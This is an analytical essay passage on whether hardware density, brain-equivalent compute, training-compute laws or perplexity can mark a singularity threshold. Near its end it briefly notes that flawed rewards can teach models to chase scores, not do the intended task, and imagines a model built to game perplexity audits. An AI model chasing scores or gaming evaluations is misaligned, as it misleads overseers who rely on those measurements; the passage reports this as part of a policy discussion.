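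The choice matters a great deal because electronics is so much faster than neurons. Kurzweil says that a connection between neurons performs about 200 operations per second and that electronics is at least a million times faster. With that advantage, a machine could pass the product form with a millionth of the brain's density. In the joint form, the date depends entirely on density, because even the electronic computers of the 1940s met the speed condition by performing more than 200 operations per second.

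The product form seems better. One fast element can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, as long as it has enough memory, so having fewer elements is not in itself a serious handicap. Kurzweil likewise says that a computer does not need to be as finely divided as the brain if its overall speed and memory match. Many slow elements replace a fast one less reliably, because if each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, a million slow elements may finish no sooner than one. A careful version would therefore require the machine to exceed the brain in both the product and speed, which for electronics is equivalent to the product form.

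Either form also needs a rule about what counts as an element. Kurzweil estimates that the particles in a one-kilogram rock perform the equivalent of 10⁴² calculations per second, far more than a brain. But the only useful calculation he finds for a rock is timing its fall when dropped, which he rates at one calculation per second. If atoms counted as elements, the singularity would have happened before the Earth formed. The definition therefore has to count only elements that do useful processing, and what is useful depends on somebody's purposes. Transistors are easy to identify as such elements, but it is harder to say which parts of a neuron do useful processing.

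### A speck of silicon

The inequality also tests how densely a machine's processing is packed, not how much processing it does in total. If a new chip had ten times the brain's d × f, a cubic millimetre of it would pass the test. But a brain has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so that piece of chip would do less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's processing. On this version, the singularity could happen when a laboratory made one working sample, even if it could not make another.

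A threshold on the total amount of computation has the opposite weakness, because a supercomputer that fills a hall can pass it however loosely packed the machine is. It also requires choosing which total to match. Bostrom uses one human brain, and Kurzweil uses all human brains combined. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney mentions a comparison of total brainpower with total computer power, and expects computers to make up most of the combined total within a few decades.

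The closest thing to a published density threshold seems to be in a novel, *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), where a singularity follows when the solar system reaches a "critical 1 MIPS per gram threshold", or a million instructions per second for each gram of matter. Stross is apparently averaging over the mass of all the planets. Since that mass hardly changes, the threshold is a total amount of computing power written as a density. It is also low, since by Kurzweil's lower estimate a gram of brain does about seven million times as much computing.

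One way to combine the two requirements, density and total amount, is to require a machine no larger than a brain that does more processing than a whole brain. A speck would fail because its total processing would be too small. Some of the designs Kurzweil discusses would pass easily if anyone built them. He says a cubic centimetre of Eric Drexler's mechanical nanocomputer, which would calculate by moving tiny rods, would have the power of 100,000 brains, and a cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuits would have the power of 100 million.

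Bostrom would probably object to using density. In a note to his paper, he points out that people use "Moore's law" to refer to the density of chips, their speed, and the computing power a dollar buys. The difference hadn't mattered much because all three had risen together, but he thought they might diverge. In 2000 he argued that forecasters should track how much computing power someone can buy for, say, $100 million. If he is right, a bulky, cheap machine matters more than a compact, unaffordable one, and density needs some other justification.

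### Light and heat

Freitas briefly explains that he prefers a low mass because signals take less time to cross a smaller brain and heat is easier to remove from it.

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. If a machine takes a billion steps per second, and every part may need a signal from any other part at each step, it can be at most about 30 centimetres wide. A machine ten times faster can be only a tenth as wide, which leaves a thousandth of the volume. To keep the same number of elements, its builders must pack them a thousand times more densely. So for a machine of this kind, the required density rises with the cube of the speed.

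The brain easily meets the same condition because it performs only 200 operations per second. Its signals travel at a few hundred feet per second, so they can cover about half a metre between operations, several times the width of a brain.

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes the effect as a fast mind would experience it. A brain-like mind that ran a million times faster than a person would experience a year every thirty seconds. To such a mind, light would seem to travel about 300 metres per second, a little slower than sound does for people. If the machine's two halves were 4,000 kilometres apart, a message between them would seem to take almost four hours, so the machine would behave more like two minds than one.

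This argument applies only when the parts need to communicate constantly. Bostrom thought that brain simulations should be fairly easy to divide among many processors, perhaps even home computers on the internet. A simulation that runs at human speed has several thousandths of a second for each step, long enough for light to travel more than a thousand kilometres. Density therefore matters little for matching a brain, but it becomes very important for running much faster than one. Density also makes wiring easier. In 1998 Bostrom welcomed a new method of stacking chips mainly because it allowed many more connections between neighbouring chips, and a shortage of connections had been holding back neural-network hardware.

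Heat limits how large, dense and fast a machine can be. A machine produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. If a cube doubles in width, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface, so each square centimetre has to carry away twice as much. Packing the elements more tightly or running them faster makes this worse, yet those are the two changes that help a machine satisfy the inequality.

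One possible way around this is reversible computing, in which a machine runs each calculation backwards after finishing it, so that it doesn't use energy to erase information. Drexler's nanocomputer would work this way. Kurzweil estimates that a kilogram of matter could eventually perform 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat. The physicist Seth Lloyd's theoretical maximum for the same kilogram is about 5 × 10⁵⁰, but reaching it would require converting the whole mass into energy. Kurzweil compares this to a thermonuclear explosion and says that a one-litre computer would have to be carefully packaged to contain it.

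IEET's *The Transcension Hypothesis* reports John Smart's view that all complex systems become denser as they develop. He thinks they use ever smaller spaces because compression makes them more efficient and better at computing, with a black hole as the limit. Nothing in this trend makes the density of the brain a threshold.

For present-day machines, heat also affects the volume used to calculate d. A bare chip is thin, but the metal fins, fans or pumped liquid that keep it from overheating can take up far more room than the chip. Counting them lowers d sharply. Blood cools the brain too, but the heart that pumps it is outside the skull. Freitas's 1979 figure included the heart because he divided by the mass of the whole body.

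## Whether the two sides of the inequality can be measured

Engineers can look up most of what they need for the machine's side of the inequality. The brain has no specification, so researchers have to estimate its side. One of the most thorough attempts is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do every cognitive task that a brain can do.

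### Three ways to estimate a brain

Carlsmith's main method counts the brain's mechanisms and asks what a computer would need to reproduce their effects. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses with other neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second. Each spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can reproduce that with a single addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike, to cover learning and the way a synapse's effect rises and fades. The total is then

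10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Simple models need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron and more detailed ones about a million, so 10¹¹ neurons need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two ranges match partly because Carlsmith rounded heavily and did not choose them independently.

His firing rate is far lower than the rates Bostrom and Kurzweil assumed, which were 100 and 200 signals per second. He bases it mainly on how much energy spikes use. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lowering Bostrom's rate to one signal per second would cut Bostrom's estimate from about 10¹⁷ to about 10¹⁵.

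Another method takes a program that does the same job as one part of the brain and scales up the computation it needs to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina, which he estimated at 10⁹ calculations per second. Two more recent neural networks, which predict the spikes that retinal cells send to the brain, would need roughly 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Estimates for the whole brain therefore range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ calculations per second.

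Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex. A program that sorts images into categories about as accurately as people do needs roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. To scale this figure up, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does the same job. He doubted that this question made sense, and compared it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

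The third method uses energy to set an upper limit. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace each operation, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Neither assumption follows from physics, since in theory a computer can calculate while erasing almost nothing. But neurons waste so much energy that Carlsmith thought the limit very probably held.

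Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. The amount that is enough might be less than the brain uses, because a better design could do the same work with less processing. The inequality requires the amount of processing the brain actually does, and he argues that the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has several meanings that give different answers.

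### What counts as an operation

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain's computation, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, but says that the question of how much a brain computes has "no canonical answer". Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end. Including the processing in neurons' dendrites raises the estimate, and including slower chemical signals and the activity of glia, the brain's other main type of cell, raises it further.

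Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, go down to molecules. They count an operation whenever a synapse releases a molecule of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across, or a molecule binds on the other side. Their sum is

10¹¹ neurons × 10 firings per second × 10³ synapses × 10⁴ molecules = 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Counting firings of neurons or synapses instead gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, and counting only the information in the spikes gives a few times 10¹². The paper therefore contains estimates for the same brain that differ by a factor of several million.

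Counting molecular operations also has the odd consequence that most of a person's processing takes place outside the brain, in organs such as the liver and muscles. By Lloyd and Reilly's count, the cells of a human body perform 10²⁰ to 10²² molecular operations per second, and the brain accounts for at most a few percent of them. The comparison with computers is uneven, because the paper counts each switch of a transistor as one operation, even though many electrons move during it.

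The AI researcher Dettmers argued in a 2015 blog post that multiplying synapses by firing rates leaves out most of what the brain computes. Dendrites can also produce spikes, which make a single neuron behave rather like a small neural network. He estimated the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith, and concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century.

Such a count can be far off, as Carlsmith illustrates with the V100, a chip Nvidia released in 2017. It has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times fewer, because each arithmetic operation takes many transistors.

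Engineers can correct this mistake because they designed the chip. Neuroscientists do not yet know which level of the brain corresponds to the arithmetic and which to the transistors. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of a 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods did not reveal how it processed information.

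### When machines passed the estimates

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If hardware doubled every two years, it would take about 27 years to cross that range. It would take 13 years to cross Sharma's hundredfold range and about 43 to cross the gap between Lloyd and Reilly's lowest and highest counts.

Supercomputers crossed Carlsmith's range faster, in 16 years. The table gives the first machine to pass each level. The supercomputer dates are based on scores on a standard benchmark with 64-bit numbers, and the chip dates are based on manufacturers' peak ratings at lower precision.

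| FLOP/s | First supercomputer | First single chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 | Nvidia P100, 2016 |
| 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Nvidia V100, 2017 |
| 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 | Nvidia H100, 2022 |
| 10¹⁶ | K computer, 2011 | Nvidia B200, 2024 |
| 10¹⁷ | Summit, 2018 | None of ordinary size |

Hardware could therefore have reached a threshold of one brain in any year from 2002 to 2024, or might not have reached it yet, depending on the estimate and on whether the machine has to be a single chip. "A single chip" also needs a definition, because Cerebras sells a processor the size of a dinner plate, cut in one piece from a silicon wafer, which it has rated above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s since 2024. A whole data centre could also count as the machine. One that draws 300 megawatts and gets 10¹² FLOPs from each joule, Sharma's allowance for real workloads, would perform 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s,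 which exceeds Lloyd and Reilly's molecular count but not Dettmers's estimate.

Peak ratings also overstate how fast chips run in ordinary use. Sharma gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for Nvidia's Rubin, which entered volume production in 2026. This rating uses 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough to represent what happens at a synapse. A Rubin chip draws about 2,000 watts, so on Sharma's allowance it sustains roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in ordinary use. That is a fifth of Sharma's central value for the brain, although the chip's peak rating exceeds that value.

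FLOP/s also don't measure memory. The V100 matched Moravec's figure for the brain's speed, but it holds only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes. If each synapse takes one byte to store, the brain's synapses, by Carlsmith's count, would fill 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips. Hardware would have reached a threshold based on memory years later than one based on speed.

### Density, element by element

The density-speed inequality uses the number of elements and their operating speed instead of FLOP/s. Electronic computers have met the speed condition since the 1940s, and a modern chip runs at about two billion cycles a second, so only the density condition is in doubt.

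Carlsmith puts the brain's volume at 1.5 litres and its neuron count at about 86 billion. Nvidia's B200 chip has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, which together cover about 16 square centimetres and are roughly three-quarters of a millimetre thick, giving a volume of about 1.2 cubic centimetres. Nvidia also sells a rack of 72 of these chips that takes up about 1.4 cubic metres.

| What one counts | Elements per cubic centimetre |
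|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 57 million |
| Synapses in the brain | 70 to 700 billion |
| Transistors in the bare chip | 170 billion |
| Transistors in the rack's 72 chips | 10 million |

The bare chip is about 3,000 times as dense as the brain if neurons are counted as the brain's elements. If synapses are counted instead, the chip's density falls within the range of estimates for the brain, so it is unknown which is denser. The rack is less dense than the brain on either count, by a factor of more than five for neurons and of thousands for synapses. The joint form of the inequality requires the machine to exceed the brain in density and speed separately, so whether current hardware satisfies it depends on whether the chip or the rack is measured and which brain elements are counted.

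Smaller choices can also change the result. The transistors and their wiring occupy only about the top hundredth of a millimetre of the chip, and the rest is silicon that supports them. Counting only the working layer raises the chip's density to about 13 trillion per cubic centimetre, well above any estimate for synapses. Most of the electronic elements in the rack are memory cells. Each B200 has about 1.5 trillion in its fast memory, and including these raises the rack's density to nearly 90 million per cubic centimetre, above that of neurons.

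The density of neurons also varies within the brain. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, contains about 69 billion of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume. The other nine-tenths has about 13 million neurons per cubic centimetre, only slightly more than the number of transistors per cubic centimetre in the rack. Some people have been born without a cerebellum, and in a few reported cases their intelligence was only mildly affected, so one could argue for leaving it out of the comparison.

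A single transistor is also a poor match for a synapse. Carlsmith cites a figure of about 3,000 transistors for a digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers. If a synapse does the work of one such circuit, the bare chip has the equivalent of 57 million synapses per cubic centimetre, at least a thousand times fewer than the brain.

### The Intel 4004

Under the product form, speed can make up for low density. Intel's 4004, which went on sale in 1971 as the first commercial microprocessor, shows how easily it can do so. The chip had about 2,300 transistors and a clock that ticked up to 740,000 times a second, on a piece of silicon with an area of 12 square millimetres. Assume that the silicon was half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of 0.006 cubic centimetres. Then

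2,300 × 740,000 ÷ 0.006 ≈ 280 billion transistor-ticks per second per cubic centimetre.

Carlsmith estimates that the brain produces 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. Dividing by a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres gives between 7 billion and 700 billion spikes per second per cubic centimetre. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses a mean firing rate of 0.7 per second. It gives the number of synapses as 500 billion, but its result of about 20 trillion operations per second per watt requires 500 trillion. With 500 trillion synapses, the brain has about 230 billion synaptic events per second per cubic centimetre, slightly fewer than the 4004's transistor-ticks.

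The calculation counts a tick at a transistor as equal to a spike at a synapse, and it assumes that every transistor switches on every tick. If only a tenth of them do, the chip's figure drops to 28 billion, which is below Olin-Ammentorp's figures but still within Carlsmith's range. Including the volume of the ceramic case, about half a cubic centimetre, would instead lower the original result to about 3 billion, just below that range. But these corrections do not delay the crossing of the threshold for long. Intel's 8086, from 1978, had 29,000 transistors on 33 square millimetres and a clock that ticked 5 million times a second. As a bare chip, it passes even the highest of these figures for the brain if only a tenth of its transistors switch on each tick.

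With transistors and synapses as the elements, the product form puts the singularity in the 1970s. A defender who rejects that date has to count something else, and the obvious choice is useful arithmetic. If a rack about the size of the B200's holds 72 Rubin chips running at their peak rating, it performs about 2.6 trillion FLOP/s per cubic centimetre. The brain performs 0.7 trillion if its total is 10¹⁵, the amount Carlsmith thought probably enough, and 7 trillion if its total is Sharma's 10¹⁶. The rack therefore exceeds the brain only on the lower estimate. Changing the unit moves the threshold by about half a century, from an early microprocessor to the newest hardware on sale.

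### Measurement and convention

The machine's figures are as objective as any in engineering. The number of neurons in the human brain is also fairly well established, with a published estimate of 86 billion, plus or minus about 8 billion.

The number of synapses and the average firing rate are facts too, but researchers know each only to within a factor of about ten. Together they account for a factor of 100 in Carlsmith's 10,000-fold range, and better instruments should narrow that part. The rest comes from the 1 to 100 FLOPs he allows per spike. Part of this uncertainty is also factual, since experiments could show how much detail a model needs to perform as well as a brain. Estimates of such facts can change a lot. Carlsmith notes that the accepted ratio of glia to neurons was ten to one for years, until better counts put it near one to one.

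Someone still has to decide whether the element is a neuron, a synapse or a molecule, whether the machine includes its cooling and memory, and how precise an operation must be. Better measurements would make the figure for each option more exact, but they could not determine which option to use.

A defender can reply that useful measurements often depend on conventions. Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, but Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller when measured from its base on the sea floor. Surveyors can measure both heights accurately, and using sea level causes no trouble because everyone knows the convention. A standards body could likewise set the brain's figures at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 1.5 litres, and require a machine to sustain more than that rate in 8-bit arithmetic within the same volume, including its cooling. Two laboratories could then test the same machine and agree, and they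 could track progress towards the threshold even if it was somewhat arbitrary.

This reply seems right but incomplete. A fixed convention would give one date, and people who disagreed about the brain could still use it. But anyone who fixes it now already knows which machines would pass under each rule, and can choose a rule that puts the singularity in the 1970s, in 2024 or in the future. The convention would be more convincing if whoever proposed it published it before any machine had met it and gave a reason for the level they chose.

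## Whether crossing the threshold brings what Good and Vinge described

Suppose a standards body fixed such a convention and a machine met it. Whether an intelligence explosion would follow depends on how hardware is related to it. Enough hardware might be necessary for an explosion, so that none could happen before machines crossed the threshold. It might be sufficient, so that crossing the threshold would bring one about. Or computing power and machine ability might only be correlated, usually rising together but with either able to come first. A hardware definition refers to the same event as Good's only if the threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

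### The same chip, two programs

Hardware alone is not strictly sufficient, because the same chips can run a weather forecast or a program that designs AI systems, and only the second could start Good's loop.

The best argument for a hardware threshold is that hardware is sufficient in a looser sense, because once it is cheap, somebody will soon find the right program. Suppose a researcher has to train a thousand versions of a program to find one that works, and each takes a day. The search takes almost three years. On a computer a thousand times faster, it takes one day, and the researcher needs no more insight than before.

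The history of language models supports this reply. Across many families of models, errors in predicting text have fallen smoothly as developers used more computing power for training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI in simplified form as building a large computer, using it to train a model on a lot of data, and then adapting the model to particular tasks. Most of the ability comes from the training, not from people designing it piece by piece.

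*Can Intelligence Explode?* discusses AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that would make the best possible decisions in any environment if it had infinite computing power. With unlimited hardware, nobody would need to discover a better program. But no real computer can run AIXI, so this does not show that any finite amount of hardware would be enough. Hutter adds that many practical learning programs eventually stop improving, however much computing power they get.

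The case that more hardware is necessary is stronger, though it doesn't support any particular threshold. Hutter imagines a society of software minds living on a fixed amount of computing power. He expects them to have new inventions, fashions and art, but says an intelligence explosion "seems implausible" there, even if they improve their algorithms. If he is right, an explosion needs growing hardware. That doesn't mean the hardware has to reach the level of a human brain, because a better algorithm can do the same work with less computing. If better algorithms cut the computing a task needs to a third each year, the task would need 1/81 of the original amount after four years.

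New methods can also change the pace of progress. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single index of capability. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Since then, the best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The comparison does not fully separate software from hardware, because reasoning models write far more text for each answer and so use more computing power. But anyone who tracked only chip density and speed would have missed the change.

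Hardware and capability are therefore strongly correlated, and some minimum of hardware is necessary. Nobody has shown that brain-level hardware is that minimum. Vinge allowed that a mind might run, though slowly, on much weaker machines.

### A society that speeds up

Even a perfect program might gain less from faster hardware than the density-speed inequality implies. Hutter, like Chalmers, separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and he shows the difference with a thought experiment.

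If a computer simulates both software people and everything around them, doubling its speed makes the people think twice as fast, but their clocks tick, their rivers flow and their friends reply twice as fast too. A ten-minute conversation still takes ten minutes by their clocks, and nobody has become more intelligent. The inhabitants can detect the change only if they can see the outside world, which will appear to slow down. The people there will look slower but no less intelligent.

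The owners could keep speeding up the computer along a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The inhabitants' endless future would then fit into a finite stretch of outside time. The computer's speed would have a singularity in the mathematical sense, but life inside the virtual world would go on as usual.

The result depends on what the extra computing power speeds up.

| Use of the extra computing power | What Hutter expects |
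|---|---|
| To speed up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally | Nobody inside notices any change |
| To speed up one agent only | It can think longer about each observation, so it decides better, perhaps up to a limit |
| To speed up the surroundings only | The agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think |
| To add more inhabitants | No individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might |

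The thought experiment shows that speed matters only relative to something else, but speed can still be important. A society running a thousand times faster than the world outside it could do a thousand years of mathematics in one outside year. That would change the outside world even if the society's mathematicians were no better than before.

Real machines are closer to the second row, because laboratories and chip factories do not speed up when a computer does. If an AI that designs chips thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and a factory takes three months to make its chip, the AI can do 250 years' worth of human thinking while it waits. But it may run out of new evidence to think about long before the chip arrives.

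Speed alone could still produce something that resembles Vinge's prediction horizon. Hutter expects outsiders to lose track of the fast society. At first they could record its activity and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind, but eventually their equipment could not keep up. They might then be unable to predict anything about the society, even though its members were no more intelligent than they were. This would not meet Vinge's definition, because he requires the unpredictability to come from greater minds. The society would also contain no ultraintelligent machine of the kind Good described.

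The line between speed and intelligence is not perfectly clear. Hutter asks whether a program is more intelligent than another that gives exactly the same answers more slowly. A chess program that needs an hour to find a good move might be unbeatable in a game played by post, but it will lose a five-minute game, where speed looks like part of its skill.

Some tasks also limit how good performance can get. In noughts and crosses, a program that never makes a mistake cannot play better, however fast its processor. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play would take far more computing power than anyone has. Hutter and a colleague have proposed a general measure of intelligence that also has a maximum. It averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Scores run from 0 to 1, and AIXI has the highest possible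 score.

If people were already near the top of that scale, machines could become enormously faster than people but only slightly more intelligent. Hutter doubts that people are near the top but cannot rule it out.

### Measures that ignore the substrate

A different approach is to measure what a system can do and ignore what it is made of. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a quantity called "intelligence density":

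I = log₂ N ÷ C,

where N is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the number of bits needed to describe the system, including its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help anyone write a shorter description of the other. In spite of the name, the measure divides by length of description, not by volume or mass. A program gets the same score whether it runs on chips, in neurons or with pencil and paper, and a faster computer does not change it.

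For example, a multiplication table up to 10 × 10 has 100 entries. At Choi's 7 bits per entry, C is 700 and log₂ N is 6.6, so I is 6.6 ÷ 700, or about 0.009. Extending the table to 100 × 100 makes C a hundred times larger but only doubles log₂ N, so I drops to about 0.0002.

The method taught in schools needs only the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits, so C is about 800. For two numbers of n digits each, there are about 10²ⁿ possible pairs, which gives

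I ≈ 6.6n ÷ 800.

This is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 8.3 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising with n. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its intelligence density grows without limit as the domain does, and memorises it if the density falls towards zero.

An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length falls between the two. Handling numbers twice as long takes about twice as many logic gates, so the density stays roughly constant. In Choi's terms, the circuit computes addition without knowing it. Extra hardware therefore doesn't count if it only extends the same operation to larger cases.

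Intelligence density can be extremely low even when the hardware is dense and fast. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a ready-made reply to every possible conversation. For conversations of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need 10⁴⁰⁰ replies, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If someone could build it from the densest and fastest memory chips, it would easily pass the density-speed inequality, but its intelligence density would be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

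Choi's measure captures the difference between two programs on one chip, which the inequality cannot do, but it does not supply a better threshold for the singularity. By Choi's criterion, human brains, large language models and the school method of multiplication all count as knowing their domains, so the criterion does not mark a point where machines surpass people. Comparing values of I does not help either, because a narrow program has a much shorter description than a general one. Choi gives the brain about 10¹⁴ bits, so at multiplication the 800-bit method would have more than 100 billion times the brain's intelligence density. A program that only repeated its input would also score very highly at repeating, because it would have a short description and any number of independent outputs.

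The measure also depends on conventions. Describing each number in a neural network with 32 bits instead of 16 doubles C and halves I. Choi compares this to physics, where researchers can describe the same matter as quarks or as atoms, and argues that the choice does not affect whether the density grows without limit. That answer works for Choi's test of knowing, but a threshold on the value of I would raise the same kind of dispute as choosing between neurons and synapses.

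*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) instead defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system achieves per unit of information it irreversibly processes. If two machines achieve the same result but one irreversibly processes ten times as much information, that machine scores a tenth as high as the other. The density-speed inequality would tend to favour the more wasteful machine.

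### Training compute in law

Lawmakers needed a measurable stand-in for dangerous capability and chose the total computing used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

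These thresholds are set in total operations, not operations per second, so they do not measure how powerful a machine is. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the rate Carlsmith thought probably enough to match a brain, would reach the European threshold after about 320 years and the Californian one after about 3,200. A company with thousands of faster chips can reach either in months.

A compute threshold is attractive mainly because a developer can calculate the training compute before starting, whereas tests of a model's abilities cannot be run until the model exists. The European Act also describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws of this kind are largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI. Pretraining is the first stage of training,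 in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo warned that companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer before they answer.

A compute threshold can miss much of the progress in AI capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that, as AI does more of the research on algorithms, capability could rise faster without much larger training runs.

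In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the figures, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. He guessed that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods could produce a model of the same quality with about a third of that. If so, the Californian threshold would cover the strongest models when they first appeared but might not cover equally strong ones soon afterwards.

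Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up research. He did not propose dropping compute altogether, since it is still an important input to AI development.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure that is closer to what a model has learned. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it always gave the correct token a probability of a quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, and lower is better for both.

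OpenAI measures its models mainly on its own computer code. On that test, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a later model had about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to guessing among 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to guessing among 2.1.

That small improvement in guessing came with much greater ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results began when the company moved to the model with a loss of 0.76. This is some of the best evidence that crossing a level on a simple scale can accompany an abrupt change. But researchers identified the level afterwards, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear there. He expects further transformative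 abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. He acknowledged several weaknesses in the proposal: companies use different data, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out improvements made after pretraining. He also acknowledged that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and that tiny improvements near it may bring large gains in intelligence.

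Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main thing loss leaves out is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives scores that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, taken from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

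| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but a lower score. A limit set at 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also differ in score, though by less, with 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

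The pattern extended beyond a few models. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period must have come from later training and reasoning. Loss began to fall substantially again with GPT-5.3, so perplexity may track capability better in some periods than in others.

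A limit on pretraining might also change what companies do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's reply, including the concern that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Kaplan warned that flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores instead of doing the intended task. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods.

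Companies could also game their perplexity scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity becomes infinite if the test contains a single Z, so it would score as the worst possible model and never reach any limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from honest changes, such as splitting text into tokens differently or training a model to predict several tokens at once.

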